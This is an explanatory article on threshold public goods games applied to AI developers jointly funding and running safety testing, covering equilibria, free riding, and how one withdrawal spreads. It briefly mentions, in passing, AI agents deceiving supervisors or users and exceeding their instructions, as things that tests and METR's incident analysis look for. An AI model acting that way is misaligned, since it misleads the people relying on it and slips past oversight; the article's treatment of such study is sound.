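# Threshold public goods games and joint AI safety testing: when one developer's withdrawal leads others to withdraw

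## Joint safety testing as a game among developers

A threshold public goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to something that benefits all of them, but that is produced only if enough of them contribute. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have applied such games to voting, petitions and climate policy (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020, *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*). AI developers face a similar problem when they consider testing the safety of their systems together.

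Safety tests check an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving its supervisors. A shared testing programme is a set of such tests that several developers jointly fund, run or open their models to, with results that benefit all of them. It could consist of a jointly funded evaluator, a common set of tests, access to each other's models, shared incident reports, or some mix of these.

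Most of these have a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear power industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites it as an example. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and both relaxed some safeguards to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that more standardized tests would make another round easier. In March 2025, the members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), signed a voluntary agreement to share reports of flaws in models, threats such as unauthorized access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *Information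 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Six companies have also pledged to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This is not yet a shared programme, because each company would hire its own auditor.

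### Why a developer might leave the cost to others

Taking part requires staff time and computing power, and a developer that does so can lose its place in the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Firms also hold back from sharing test results because they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

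A developer that pays for safety testing does not keep all of the benefits. A method it finds for detecting a dangerous ability can also work on its rivals' models, and preventing an accident spares the whole industry a loss of public trust. People outside the industry benefit too, because many of those whom an unsafe system could harm are neither its makers nor its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar problem in a supply chain where one firm provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value that its investment creates.

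A public good is something everyone in a group can benefit from whether or not they contributed, and one member's benefit leaves no less for the others. Free riding means benefiting without contributing. Joint safety testing fits this definition imperfectly, because the Forum has so far piloted its sharing among members only, so a firm that quit could lose access to the reports. The firm would still benefit if its rivals' better-tested models caused fewer accidents. The free-rider problem concerns benefits like this, which nobody can withhold from a firm that doesn't contribute.

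### The linear game, in which nobody pays

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player gains and loses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice.

In the linear public goods game, every contribution adds the same benefit, however many others have contributed. For example, in a group of six developers, a contributor might give up 2 units so that each developer, itself included, receives 1. The group gains because the total benefit is 6, but the contributor gets back only 1 of the 2 units it gave up.

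| Other developers contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Payoff from staying out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In every column, a developer gets 1 more by staying out than by contributing. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for nobody to contribute, which gives everyone 0, although each of the six would get 4 if they all contributed. The same problem arises whenever a contributor gives up more than the contribution returns to them but less than it returns to the group (here, any amount between 1 and 6).

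In the table, when one developer leaves, each of the others loses 1, but the difference between their payoffs from contributing and staying out does not change. In a linear game, therefore, one developer's withdrawal gives the others no new reason to withdraw. For one departure to cause others through the payoffs, the benefit must depend nonlinearly on the number of contributors.

### What a threshold changes

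Suppose instead that the programme yields nothing unless at least M = 4 of the N = 6 developers contribute. Once four contribute, it yields its full benefit, worth B = 10 to each developer whether or not it contributed. The cost to each contributor is still c = 2. These numbers are used throughout as an illustration, not as an estimate of what testing costs or is worth.

A developer that knows exactly three others will contribute does best to contribute too, even if it is purely selfish. If it joins, the programme works and it gets 10 − 2 = 8. If it stays out, the programme fails and it gets 0. Game theorists call such a developer pivotal because its choice decides whether the threshold is met. If two or fewer others contribute, the programme fails regardless and its contribution would be wasted. If four or five others contribute, the programme works without it, so it does better to stay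 out and get 10 than to contribute and get 8.

A developer's best choice therefore depends on how many others contribute, so one withdrawal can lead others to withdraw. If exactly four developers take part and one leaves, the remaining three each contribute 2 and get nothing in return. Unless one of the two developers that had not taken part joins, each of the three would do better to leave as well.

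The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports early experiments on threshold games, in which small groups received a sum of money only if a specified number of members contributed a fixed amount. Groups that could talk beforehand chose exactly as many contributors as they needed, and they obtained the money every time. Groups that could not talk fell short 35 percent of the time, and slightly more than half of those that succeeded collected more contributions than they needed. The three researchers attributed the success of the groups that talked to "criticalness", meaning that each chosen contributor knew the money depended on them and on every other chosen contributor.

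A year later, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, worked out the Nash equilibria for a good that a group gets either whole or not at all, with and without a refund when contributions fall short. They found that under both rules there is an equilibrium in which exactly the efficient number of people contribute, which would be four in the example.

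Nöldeke and Peña (2020) restate the no-refund version in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*. The players are identical, choose simultaneously, and know the threshold, the group size and the cost. They call it a deliberately stark model. Real developers differ in size and caution, watch each other for years, and don't know the threshold.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

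People arguing about AI companies often use one of two simpler, two-player games. In both games, the players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, where defecting means staying out of a joint effort or leaving it after joining. The games differ in a player's best reply to a partner who cooperates.

In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the six-player linear game above, the best reply is always to defect. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic safety scenarios, includes one in which two fictional AI companies negotiate a joint standard against misuse. The company whose safety lead narrates the scenario does best if it loosens its own safeguards while the rival enforces strict ones, because it gains the profitable customers and the rival's safeguards still keep out many bad actors. It does worst if it enforces while the rival loosens, so loosening is the better choice whatever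 the rival does.

The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) reports an experiment with a two-player version, in which choosing the hare guarantees a fixed payoff and choosing the stag succeeds only if the other player chooses it too. There are two Nash equilibria, one where both choose the stag and one where both choose the hare, and both players do better in the first. A player gains nothing by choosing the hare when the other chooses the stag, so a player who defects does so because they doubt the other will cooperate.

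Suppose there are only two developers, both of whom must contribute, with the same benefit of 10 and cost of 2. If the other developer contributes with probability p, contributing yields 8 with probability p and −2 otherwise, while staying out yields 0. Contributing is therefore better on average when 8p − 2(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p is above 0.2, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma staying out is better for every value of p.

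When every member of a group is needed, the threshold game is a stag hunt with more hunters. Nöldeke and Peña class this case as an "assurance problem", a term from the economist Amartya Sen. Larger groups require more trust, though. If all six developers were needed and each decided independently, the same calculation would require each of the other five to take part with a probability of about 72 percent.

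When four of six developers must contribute, the game has features of both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that expects three others to contribute has reason to join them, because its contribution would meet the threshold. If it expects four or five others to contribute, it is tempted to free ride. Treating joint testing as a prisoner's dilemma is therefore too pessimistic if there is a real threshold, and treating it as a stag hunt is too optimistic if the programme can succeed without one or two members.

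### The collective action problem in AI development

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) builds on a 2016 model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and gave an early and influential account of AI safety as a collective action problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, define such a problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in their own interest to defect. They worry about a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its rivals fall behind and cut theirs to catch up, and all of them end up roughly where they started, but with riskier systems.

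They then write out the payoffs for two companies and read off five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust is confidence that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside is a large gain when everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure means losing little if one cooperates and the others do not. OpenAI's summary of the work gives the example of lead-free solder, which electronics makers had to use in order to sell in the European Union. A maker that complied had little to fear from one that did not.
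- Low advantage means gaining little by defecting while others cooperate, as with a USB connector that departs from the standard and fits nothing.
- Shared downside is a heavy loss for everyone when nobody cooperates.

In the six-developer example, exposure and advantage are both 2. Exposure is what a contributor loses if the programme falls short of its threshold, and advantage is what a free rider saves if the programme meets it.

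Trust is the factor that applies least well to a threshold game. Askell and colleagues note an exception for anti-coordination games, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate. A threshold game with more members than it needs is partly of this kind, because a developer that is certain four others will contribute does better by not contributing.

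How far the account applies to AI depends on how much being first is worth. The three authors assume at least a moderate advantage for the first mover, but they concede that late entrants do better in many markets because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. In such markets, companies gain less from speed and from cutting corners. To study a bad case, the authors also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this. They left open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem, and the question remains open. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. It finds that an equilibrium in which both firms race persists even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can.

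Askell and colleagues recognized that when one company visibly loses confidence in another, the other can respond in kind and cooperation can spiral downward. But their payoff table has only two companies, so it cannot show withdrawal spreading to a third. Larger groups can also behave in ways that pairs cannot. In *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2014) review models in which players gradually shift toward whichever of two options has the higher payoff. Two-player games have at most one mix of the two options at which their payoffs are equal, while d-player games can have as many as d − 1. These mixes may separate groups that build up cooperation from groups that lose it. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) applies a model of this kind to AI researchers, who keep or ignore a norm that succeeds only if a large enough fraction of them keep it.

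The question is when one developer's withdrawal from a shared testing programme leads others to withdraw, and where the chain stops. Each step in answering it depends on the one before. An analyst has to decide which parts of safety testing have a threshold before calculating who would contribute, and has to find the stable outcomes before looking for the tipping point, the share of contributors below which cooperation shrinks and above which it grows. The analyst can then use the same reasoning to compare one large group with several smaller ones and to trace a chain of withdrawals developer by developer. Experiments with real people come next, because the calculations assume players who are better informed and more consistent than most people are. The analyst needs all these results before choosing rules that keep a withdrawal from spreading, or judging the arrangements that developers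 had made by December 2026.

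## Decide which parts of safety testing have a threshold

Losing one member affects some tasks in a shared testing programme more than others. One developer can write a set of tests that all the others use, but an agreement to delay releases may fail if a single developer breaks it. The first step is therefore to work out, for each task, how the benefit depends on the number of contributors. Economists call this relationship a social composition function, a term from Jack Hirshleifer's work on public goods in the 1980s.

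### Five forms

The table shows the benefit to each of six developers under five such relationships. All contributions are the same size, and each developer's benefit is 10 when everyone contributes. The S-curve's values are invented, and any curve that rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off would work as well.

| Developers contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
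| Additive | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Best-shot (M = 1) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Step (M = 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| S-curve | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 10 |
| Weakest-link (M = 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Write b(k) for the benefit to each developer when k developers contribute. A developer that expects k others to contribute would raise the benefit from b(k) to b(k + 1) by joining them. If it is purely selfish, it joins only when

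b(k + 1) − b(k) > c.

The cost of contributing is again 2. In the additive form, each contribution adds about 1.7, so a player never gains by contributing, and this is the linear game again. In the best-shot form, a player gains by contributing only if nobody else does. In the weakest-link form, a player gains only if all five others contribute, and in the step form only if exactly three do. On the S-curve, the third contribution adds 2.3, the fourth adds 4, and every other contribution adds less than 2, so a player gains by contributing if two or three others do.

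If the only contributor to a best-shot good quits, each of the other five gains a reason to take its place, but if one of the six contributors to a weakest-link good quits, the other five lose their reason to contribute. Nobody can free ride on a weakest-link good, because it fails without them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected free riding to be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

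Contributions can also differ in size, as when one developer tests its model for two weeks and another for six. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank a weight. Weights of 1 and 1 give a total of 8 weeks, which is the additive case. Weights of 1 and 0 give 2 weeks, the weakest-link case. Weights of 1 and 0.5 give 5 weeks, because the shorter test counts fully and the longer one counts half. Cornes (2007) calls such intermediate cases "weaker link" situations.

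### Sorting the tasks

The economist Scott Barrett applied these forms to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). For example, he treats polio vaccines as a best-shot good, because research in one country supplied the whole world, and disease eradication as a weakest-link good, because one country that harbours the disease can reinfect the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort AI safety work similarly in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, mostly with governments in mind. For developers, the parts of a shared testing programme sort roughly as follows.

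| Task | Closest form | Developers needed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a test suite | Best-shot | One |
| Paying for an evaluator | Step in money | Enough to meet the budget, perhaps one |
| Opening models to an evaluator | S-curve | Several |
| Pooling incident reports | S-curve | Several |
| Testing every frontier model, against accidents | Nearly additive | No fixed number |
| Testing every frontier model, against misuse | Weakest-link | All |
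| Holding releases until tests are done | Weakest-link, if releasing early pays little | All close rivals |

**Writing a test suite.** Once somebody has written good tests, everyone can run them. The UK government's AI Security Institute made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use in April 2024. METR, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, did the same with Hawk, its platform for running tests on a very large scale, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But test suites become less useful over time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that leading models now score so highly on many routine hacking tests that the results are not very informative, and that developers may be training on the questions. New tests therefore have to be written regularly, and every developer would prefer that somebody else write them.

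**Paying for an evaluator.** An outside evaluator needs a minimum budget for staff, computers and security before it can test anything. This threshold is an amount of money rather than a number of contributors, so one developer may be able to meet it alone. Barrett writes in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that if a good is worth more to one party than its entire cost, somebody will probably supply it, perhaps alone. If it costs more than it is worth to any one party but less than it is worth to all of them together, several have to coordinate, as European countries did to build the physics laboratory CERN.

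In the six-developer example, the programme needs four contributions of 2, for a total of 8, and is worth 10 to each developer. If the programme needed only money, one developer could pay the full 8 and still gain 2, which would make the programme a best-shot good. A threshold of four makes sense only if each developer contributes something no other developer can contribute on its behalf.

Actual budgets suggest that money is not the main obstacle. METR spent $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile of the charity. Split six ways, this would be about $1.4 million each, and any of the largest AI companies could afford all of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 to the non-profit, which studies AI progress and builds tests of AI ability. But if one developer paid for the testing, few people would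 trust the evaluator's verdict on that developer. METR is funded by donations and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it has not accepted payment from these companies for running evaluations.

**Opening models to an evaluator.** Only the developer can give access to an unreleased model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and free use of models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its first on risks across the industry, covers the most capable internal models of four companies and was written to avoid inviting comparisons between them. This is harder with fewer companies, because a report on one reveals that company's results, and if a report covers two, each can work out what the evaluator found at the other.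 Some developers may therefore open their models only alongside several others. This threshold would be soft, because a fifth or sixth company would still make the report more complete.

**Pooling incident reports.** A single report of a new flaw can warn every developer, but analysts need reports from several companies to find out how common a kind of failure is, or whether it comes from one company's training methods. To judge how often AI agents deceive their users or exceed their instructions, METR combined incidents that companies had reported to it privately with published incidents and cheating in its own tests. The mathematical model in *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) assumes more generally that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part. This cannot hold without limit, since later reports will increasingly repeat known flaws. An S-curve allows for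 both the rise in value and the levelling off.

**Testing every frontier model.** One untested model could cause the disaster that the other tests were meant to prevent. Whether this makes testing a weakest-link good depends on how likely an untested model is to cause a disaster. Suppose that testing makes a model safe, and that each untested model causes a disaster with probability q, independently of the others. If developers test k of the six models, the probability of no disaster is (1 − q)^(6 − k).

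When q is 0.1, the probability of no disaster is 53 percent if nobody tests, 90 percent if five developers do and 100 percent if all six do. Each additional test adds between 6 and 10 percentage points, so the good is close to additive, and five tests are well worth having even without the sixth. When q is 0.9, five tests bring the probability to only 10 percent, and the sixth raises it to 100. Rare accidents resemble the low-q case. Deliberate misuse is closer to the high-q case, because an attacker who can choose among models will choose the one with the weakest safeguards. The attacker can also choose models from developers outside the programme, so N has to include those developers.

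Even then, the people at risk may be able to protect themselves. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link form with an island, Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast and the whole island floods if the sea gets over the lowest dyke. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an owner could extend the dyke around the inland side of their property and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. A bank can also strengthen its own computer systems against AI-assisted hacking, however careless the developers are. The weakest-link form fits best where private protection is expensive or impossible, as it may be against an engineered disease.

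**Holding releases until tests are done.** If one of several close rivals releases an untested model, the others have delayed for little benefit, so a release hold looks like a weakest-link good. But the developer that releases early also gains customers while its rivals wait. In the example with M = 6, a developer that waits with the others gets 10 − 2 = 8. If releasing early would earn it more than 8, it will do so even when sure that the others will wait, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett puts the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals in this category and considers enforcement the greatest difficulty. The assumption of a fixed cost c is therefore less realistic for release holds than for any other part of the programme.

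### What a contribution costs

A developer that tests its own model finds faults before its customers do, even if no other developer tests anything. The cost c is what the developer spends on contributing minus these private benefits, so if contributing costs 2 and brings private benefits of 0.5, c is 1.5. If the private benefits exceed 2, the developer will contribute without any agreement, and there is no collective problem. The external auditors that six AI companies have pledged to hire could bring such benefits to each company separately.

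The rest of c is the extra staff time, computing power, delay, disclosure and legal exposure that joining brings. Computing power is the easiest of these to price. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine sets of tests. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so tests need repeating, and eight runs of everything would cost about $320,000. A single run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500. The head of a testing company told Axios that hacking tests may need unpublished software flaws, which can each cost between $50,000 and $100,000.

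The AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Still, all these sums are small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a leading model.

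The other costs are harder to quantify. Skilled staff are scarce, and Barnes writes that METR has to compete with AI companies for the same people. Some testers told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks with a model before its release, which suggests that developers are very reluctant to accept delays. Sharing results carries the competitive and legal risks already mentioned, and a test of hacking ability can itself cause a security breach. For a company that can easily afford the computers, these other costs probably make up most of c.

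Sharing also lowers some costs. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run largely the same tests, because none of them publishes results in a form the others can reuse. Brooks describes a similar saving for two owners of a square island. Protecting their land separately takes five side-lengths of dyke, while a common dyke around the coast takes four.

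### How the wrong form misleads

Sandler (2006), writing about military alliances and counter-terrorism, shows that different forms of public good can call for very different policies. Suppose an analyst treats protection against misuse as a four-of-six good when it is really a weakest-link good, which needs all six developers. If four take part, the analyst expects them to get 8 each and the two outsiders to get 10 each, and sees no need to recruit anyone else. But the programme yields nothing, so the four contributors get −2 each, and once they notice this, each does better to leave. The money set aside for keeping the four together should have been spent on persuading the other two to join.

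The opposite mistake is to require everyone to contribute when one contributor is enough. If six developers insist on unanimity before writing a common test suite, any one of them can block it. If they all agree and each contributes a full share of 2, they contribute 12 in total, although 2 from a single developer would have been enough.

Giving the whole programme a single threshold is also a mistake. If one of six members leaves, the test suite remains, the pool of incident reports becomes slightly less useful, and the release hold may end. Whether the remaining members still want to contribute therefore depends on which of these tasks they joined for.

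### Is AI safety a public good at all?

Some of the resources that go into safety work, such as computing power, money and expert staff, are not public goods. Blomquist and colleagues accept this but argue that a lower risk of catastrophe is a public good even when the resources that produced it are private.

A more difficult objection is that safety research overlaps with research into more capable AI. A better understanding of how a model works can make it easier both to supervise and to improve, so a developer that shares its findings may strengthen a rival. Blomquist and colleagues answer that some safety work can be separated fairly cleanly from capabilities research, including testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident procedures. This is encouraging because most joint testing is work of this kind. But they say that tests requiring sophisticated AI reasoning do overlap with capabilities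 research, and more tests are likely to fall into this group as models improve.

Calling safety a global public good may also weaken the responsibility of the few companies that create most of the risk, and companies may invest less in safety if they expect to give the results away. Blomquist and colleagues raise both worries. They recommend keeping responsibility clear and creating incentives for private investment, but mostly don't specify how those incentives should work.

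In *Book Review*, Anomaly (2009) argues that Barrett's later book on global public goods stretches the term too far by applying it to human rights and genetic enhancement. Anomaly would keep the term for outcomes that people readily recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. Tests for whether a model helps to make biological weapons easily meet this standard, but tests for whether its political answers are fair may not, because people disagree about what is fair.

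Benefits that only members receive weaken the incentive to stay out, but small ones don't remove it. Suppose that members' reports are worth 1 of the 10 units and that outsiders cannot see them. When four others contribute, a developer gets 9 if it stays out and 8 if it contributes, so it still does better by staying out. Contributing becomes the better choice once the members-only share is worth more than the 2 units a developer gives up to contribute.

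## Calculate who contributes when the threshold is known

If the task has a threshold, the next step is to find the Nash equilibria. The calculation is simplest when the developers are identical, choose at the same time, and all know the group size N, the threshold M, the benefit B and the cost c.

### The payoffs

Each developer's payoff depends on its own choice and on m, the total number of contributors.

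| | Fewer than M contribute | M or more contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | −c | B − c |
| Stays out | 0 | B |

In the running example (N = 6, M = 4, B = 10, c = 2), a developer that contributes gets 8 if the programme succeeds and −2 if it falls short, because contributions are not refunded. A developer that stays out gets 10 if the programme succeeds and 0 if it falls short.

B can also stand for a harm that the group avoids. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes the same kind of game in terms of a loss that everyone suffers when too few contribute. If each developer lost 10 whenever the programme failed and gained nothing when it worked, every payoff in the example would be 10 lower. The differences between payoffs would stay the same, so the equilibria would too.

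For any given m, the developers that stay out get 2 more than the contributors. But a contributor that leaves also reduces m by one, so it would not always do better outside. Its incentive to contribute is the difference between its payoffs from contributing and staying out, with the other developers' choices held fixed. If k others contribute, a developer gains B − c by contributing when k = M − 1, and loses c otherwise. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) calls the list of these gains, from k = 0 upwards, the gain sequence. In the example it is −2, −2, −2, 8, −2, −2.

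### Either nobody contributes or exactly four do

In a pure equilibrium, every developer makes a definite choice instead of leaving it to chance. Suppose that M is at least 2 and c is less than B. If nobody contributes, a developer that joined alone would lose c and get nothing, so this is an equilibrium. If some developers contribute but fewer than M, each of them would save c by leaving. If exactly M contribute, each contributor would lose B − c by leaving and each outsider would lose c by joining, so this is also an equilibrium. If more than M contribute, any one of them could leave, save c and still receive B. The only pure equilibria therefore have either no contributors or exactly M.

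The number of ways to choose M contributors from N developers is N! / (M!(N − M)!), which is 15 in the example. These 15 combinations and the one in which nobody contributes are the 16 pure equilibria among the 64 possible combinations of choices.

There are many more equilibria when contributions can vary in size. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) describes an experiment in which two players each sort 56 items of waste and share a benefit if together they recycle at least 84. Any split that adds up to exactly 84 is an equilibrium, but only one is equal, at 42 each, and that makes it easier for players to guess. When each developer either joins or doesn't, and four of six must join, no equilibrium treats all six alike in this way.

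### How slack disappears

The table shows what one contributor gains by leaving the programme while the others stay.

| Contributors before it leaves | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its payoff if it stays | 8 | 8 | 8 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Its payoff if it leaves | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from leaving | 2 | 2 | −8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does the programme work afterwards? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

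With five or six contributors, the programme continues if one withdraws. The developers' total payoff rises by 2, because the developer that withdraws saves a contribution the programme did not need. With four contributors, if one withdraws and no outsider replaces it, the programme ends and the total payoff falls from 52 to −6.

Slack, the number of contributors above the threshold, protects the programme from a withdrawal. But while there is slack, each contributor gains by leaving, so a group of six tends to shrink to the threshold of four. At four, no contributor can improve its payoff by leaving, but one might still leave for reasons outside the model, such as bankruptcy, a change of management or a court order. If each contributor has a 5 percent chance of dropping out for such reasons, the programme has an 81 percent chance of surviving with four contributors and a 99.8 percent chance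 with six.

Some slack can last if developers know that contributions may fail. A developer might pay its share but deliver its model too late for the evaluator to test it. *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a similar problem on blockchains, digital ledgers that many computers maintain together. Operators pay for computing capacity before they know whether a random draw will select them, and only those selected count towards the threshold.

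Suppose each contribution in the running example has a 90 percent chance of counting. A fifth contributor raises the chance of success from 66 to 92 percent, which is worth 2.6 to that contributor, more than the cost of 2. A sixth would raise the chance to 98 percent, but would gain only 0.7, so it stays out. Five contributors are now an equilibrium and four are not. The group would still be better off with the sixth contribution, which would be worth 3.9 to all six developers together, also more than the cost of 2. Nobody contributing also remains an equilibrium, as Zhang shows for every threshold above one.

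### The dispute over who must pay

All six developers prefer any of the 15 working arrangements to no programme. They disagree about which one to choose, because the four contributors get 8 each and the two outsiders get 10 each. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) illustrates the same problem with an email in which a manager asks for exactly two members of staff to serve as union representatives. Everyone wants representatives but hopes that two colleagues will reply first.

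Such disputes can cause long delays. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) models players who each wait for somebody else to provide a public good. A player who waits avoids the cost if another provides the good, but gets the benefit later if nobody does. Players provide the good sooner if they value it more, are more impatient, or have lower costs. The same contest can follow when one developer withdraws from a group of four. Each of the three developers now outside would gain 8 by filling the gap, but 10 if another filled it.

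A developer can also gain by refusing early. If the six announce binding decisions one after another, and each correctly predicts what later developers will do, the first two refuse and the last four contribute, because the programme needs all four of them once two have refused.

Sharing the cost equally does not remove the temptation to leave. If the programme costs 8 in total, each of six members pays 1.33 and each of five pays 1.6, but a member who isn't needed can still leave and pay nothing. Dufwenberg and Patel find that cost-sharing can determine who contributes when some players also want to return kindness. In their example, a good needs contributions from two of three players, and two of the three are friends. If only one friend contributes, alongside the third player, the other friend joins too in order to reduce the first one's share. The only strict equilibrium, meaning one in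 which any player that changed its choice would be worse off, has the two friends contributing. Without cost-sharing, joining would not help the friend, so goodwill alone would not determine who contributes. The result depends on everyone knowing how each player feels about the others, which Dufwenberg and Patel admit is a restrictive assumption. It is particularly doubtful among competing companies.

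### When developers can't agree on roles

Suppose the developers have no way to settle who contributes, and each contributes with the same probability p. Companies don't usually decide at random, but p can also describe how likely the others think a developer is to contribute.

Contributing is worth B times the probability of being pivotal, minus c. If this is positive, a developer contributes for certain, and if it is negative, the developer stays out. A developer leaves its choice to chance only if the two options are equally good, which requires the probability of being pivotal to equal c/B. Since a developer is pivotal when exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 contribute, the condition is

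[(N − 1)! / ((M − 1)!(N − M)!)] × p^(M − 1) × (1 − p)^(N − M) = c/B.

In the example this becomes 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.2, which has two solutions, p = 0.37 and p = 0.80. These are mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

At p = 0.80, the programme works 91 percent of the time and each developer's expected payoff is 7.45. If the developers had agreed on four contributors, the average payoff would have been 8.67. At p = 0.37, the programme works only 14 percent of the time and each developer's expected payoff is 0.65. Nöldeke and Peña note that the higher equilibrium is stable when players adjust gradually and the lower one is not, which matters for finding the tipping point.

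The chance of being pivotal is greatest at p = 0.6, where it is about 35 percent. If c is above 3.46, no value of p satisfies the condition, and the only equilibrium that treats all six developers alike is the one where nobody contributes. The 15 equilibria with four named contributors remain until c reaches 10, so when c is between 3.46 and 10, the programme depends on the developers being able to take different roles. A meeting just to decide who contributes could help as much as a large cut in the cost of testing.

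Nöldeke and Peña prove that adding developers without raising the threshold lowers the probability of success in the best equilibrium of this kind. If ten developers could each supply one of the four contributions, the programme would work 76 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent in a very large group. Each developer expects the others to do enough, and lowers its own p by more than the extra developers make up for.

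Developers may also know their own costs but not each other's. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in "Organizing for Collective Action", look for organisations whose members have reason to report their costs honestly and then do as the organisation asks. They find that such an organisation can do substantially better than an unorganised group when success becomes ever less likely as the group grows. In large groups, a simple organisation based on volunteers is close to the best possible.

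### One contributor or all six

When M = 1, as with a test suite that any one developer could write alone, the game is called the volunteer's dilemma. It is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to hold back, because a lone volunteer gets 8 instead of 0. There are six pure equilibria, each with a different developer as the only volunteer.

If the six can't agree on a volunteer, each stays out with probability (c/B)^(1/(N − 1)), or 72 percent. All six then stay out 14 percent of the time. Each developer's expected payoff is 8, the same as it would get by volunteering. Diekmann (1985) pointed out this low payoff in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and connected the game to the "diffusion of responsibility", in which bystanders to an emergency each leave it to the others to help.

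With only two developers, the chance that neither volunteers would be 4 percent. The mixed equilibrium therefore predicts that members of larger groups are less willing to volunteer and that larger groups fail more often. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reviews experiments and reports that they support the first prediction but typically find no evidence for the second. Even the first may not hold generally. In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), people played once in groups of 3 to about 100, and their willingness to volunteer did not consistently rise or fall with group size. A higher cost discouraged volunteers only in the smallest groups. The mixed equilibrium explains why people hold back, but its exact percentages do not forecast behavior well.

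When M = N, there is no slack to lose and no dispute about who pays.

| | M = 1 | M = 4 | M = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibria in which the programme works | 6 | 15 | 1 |
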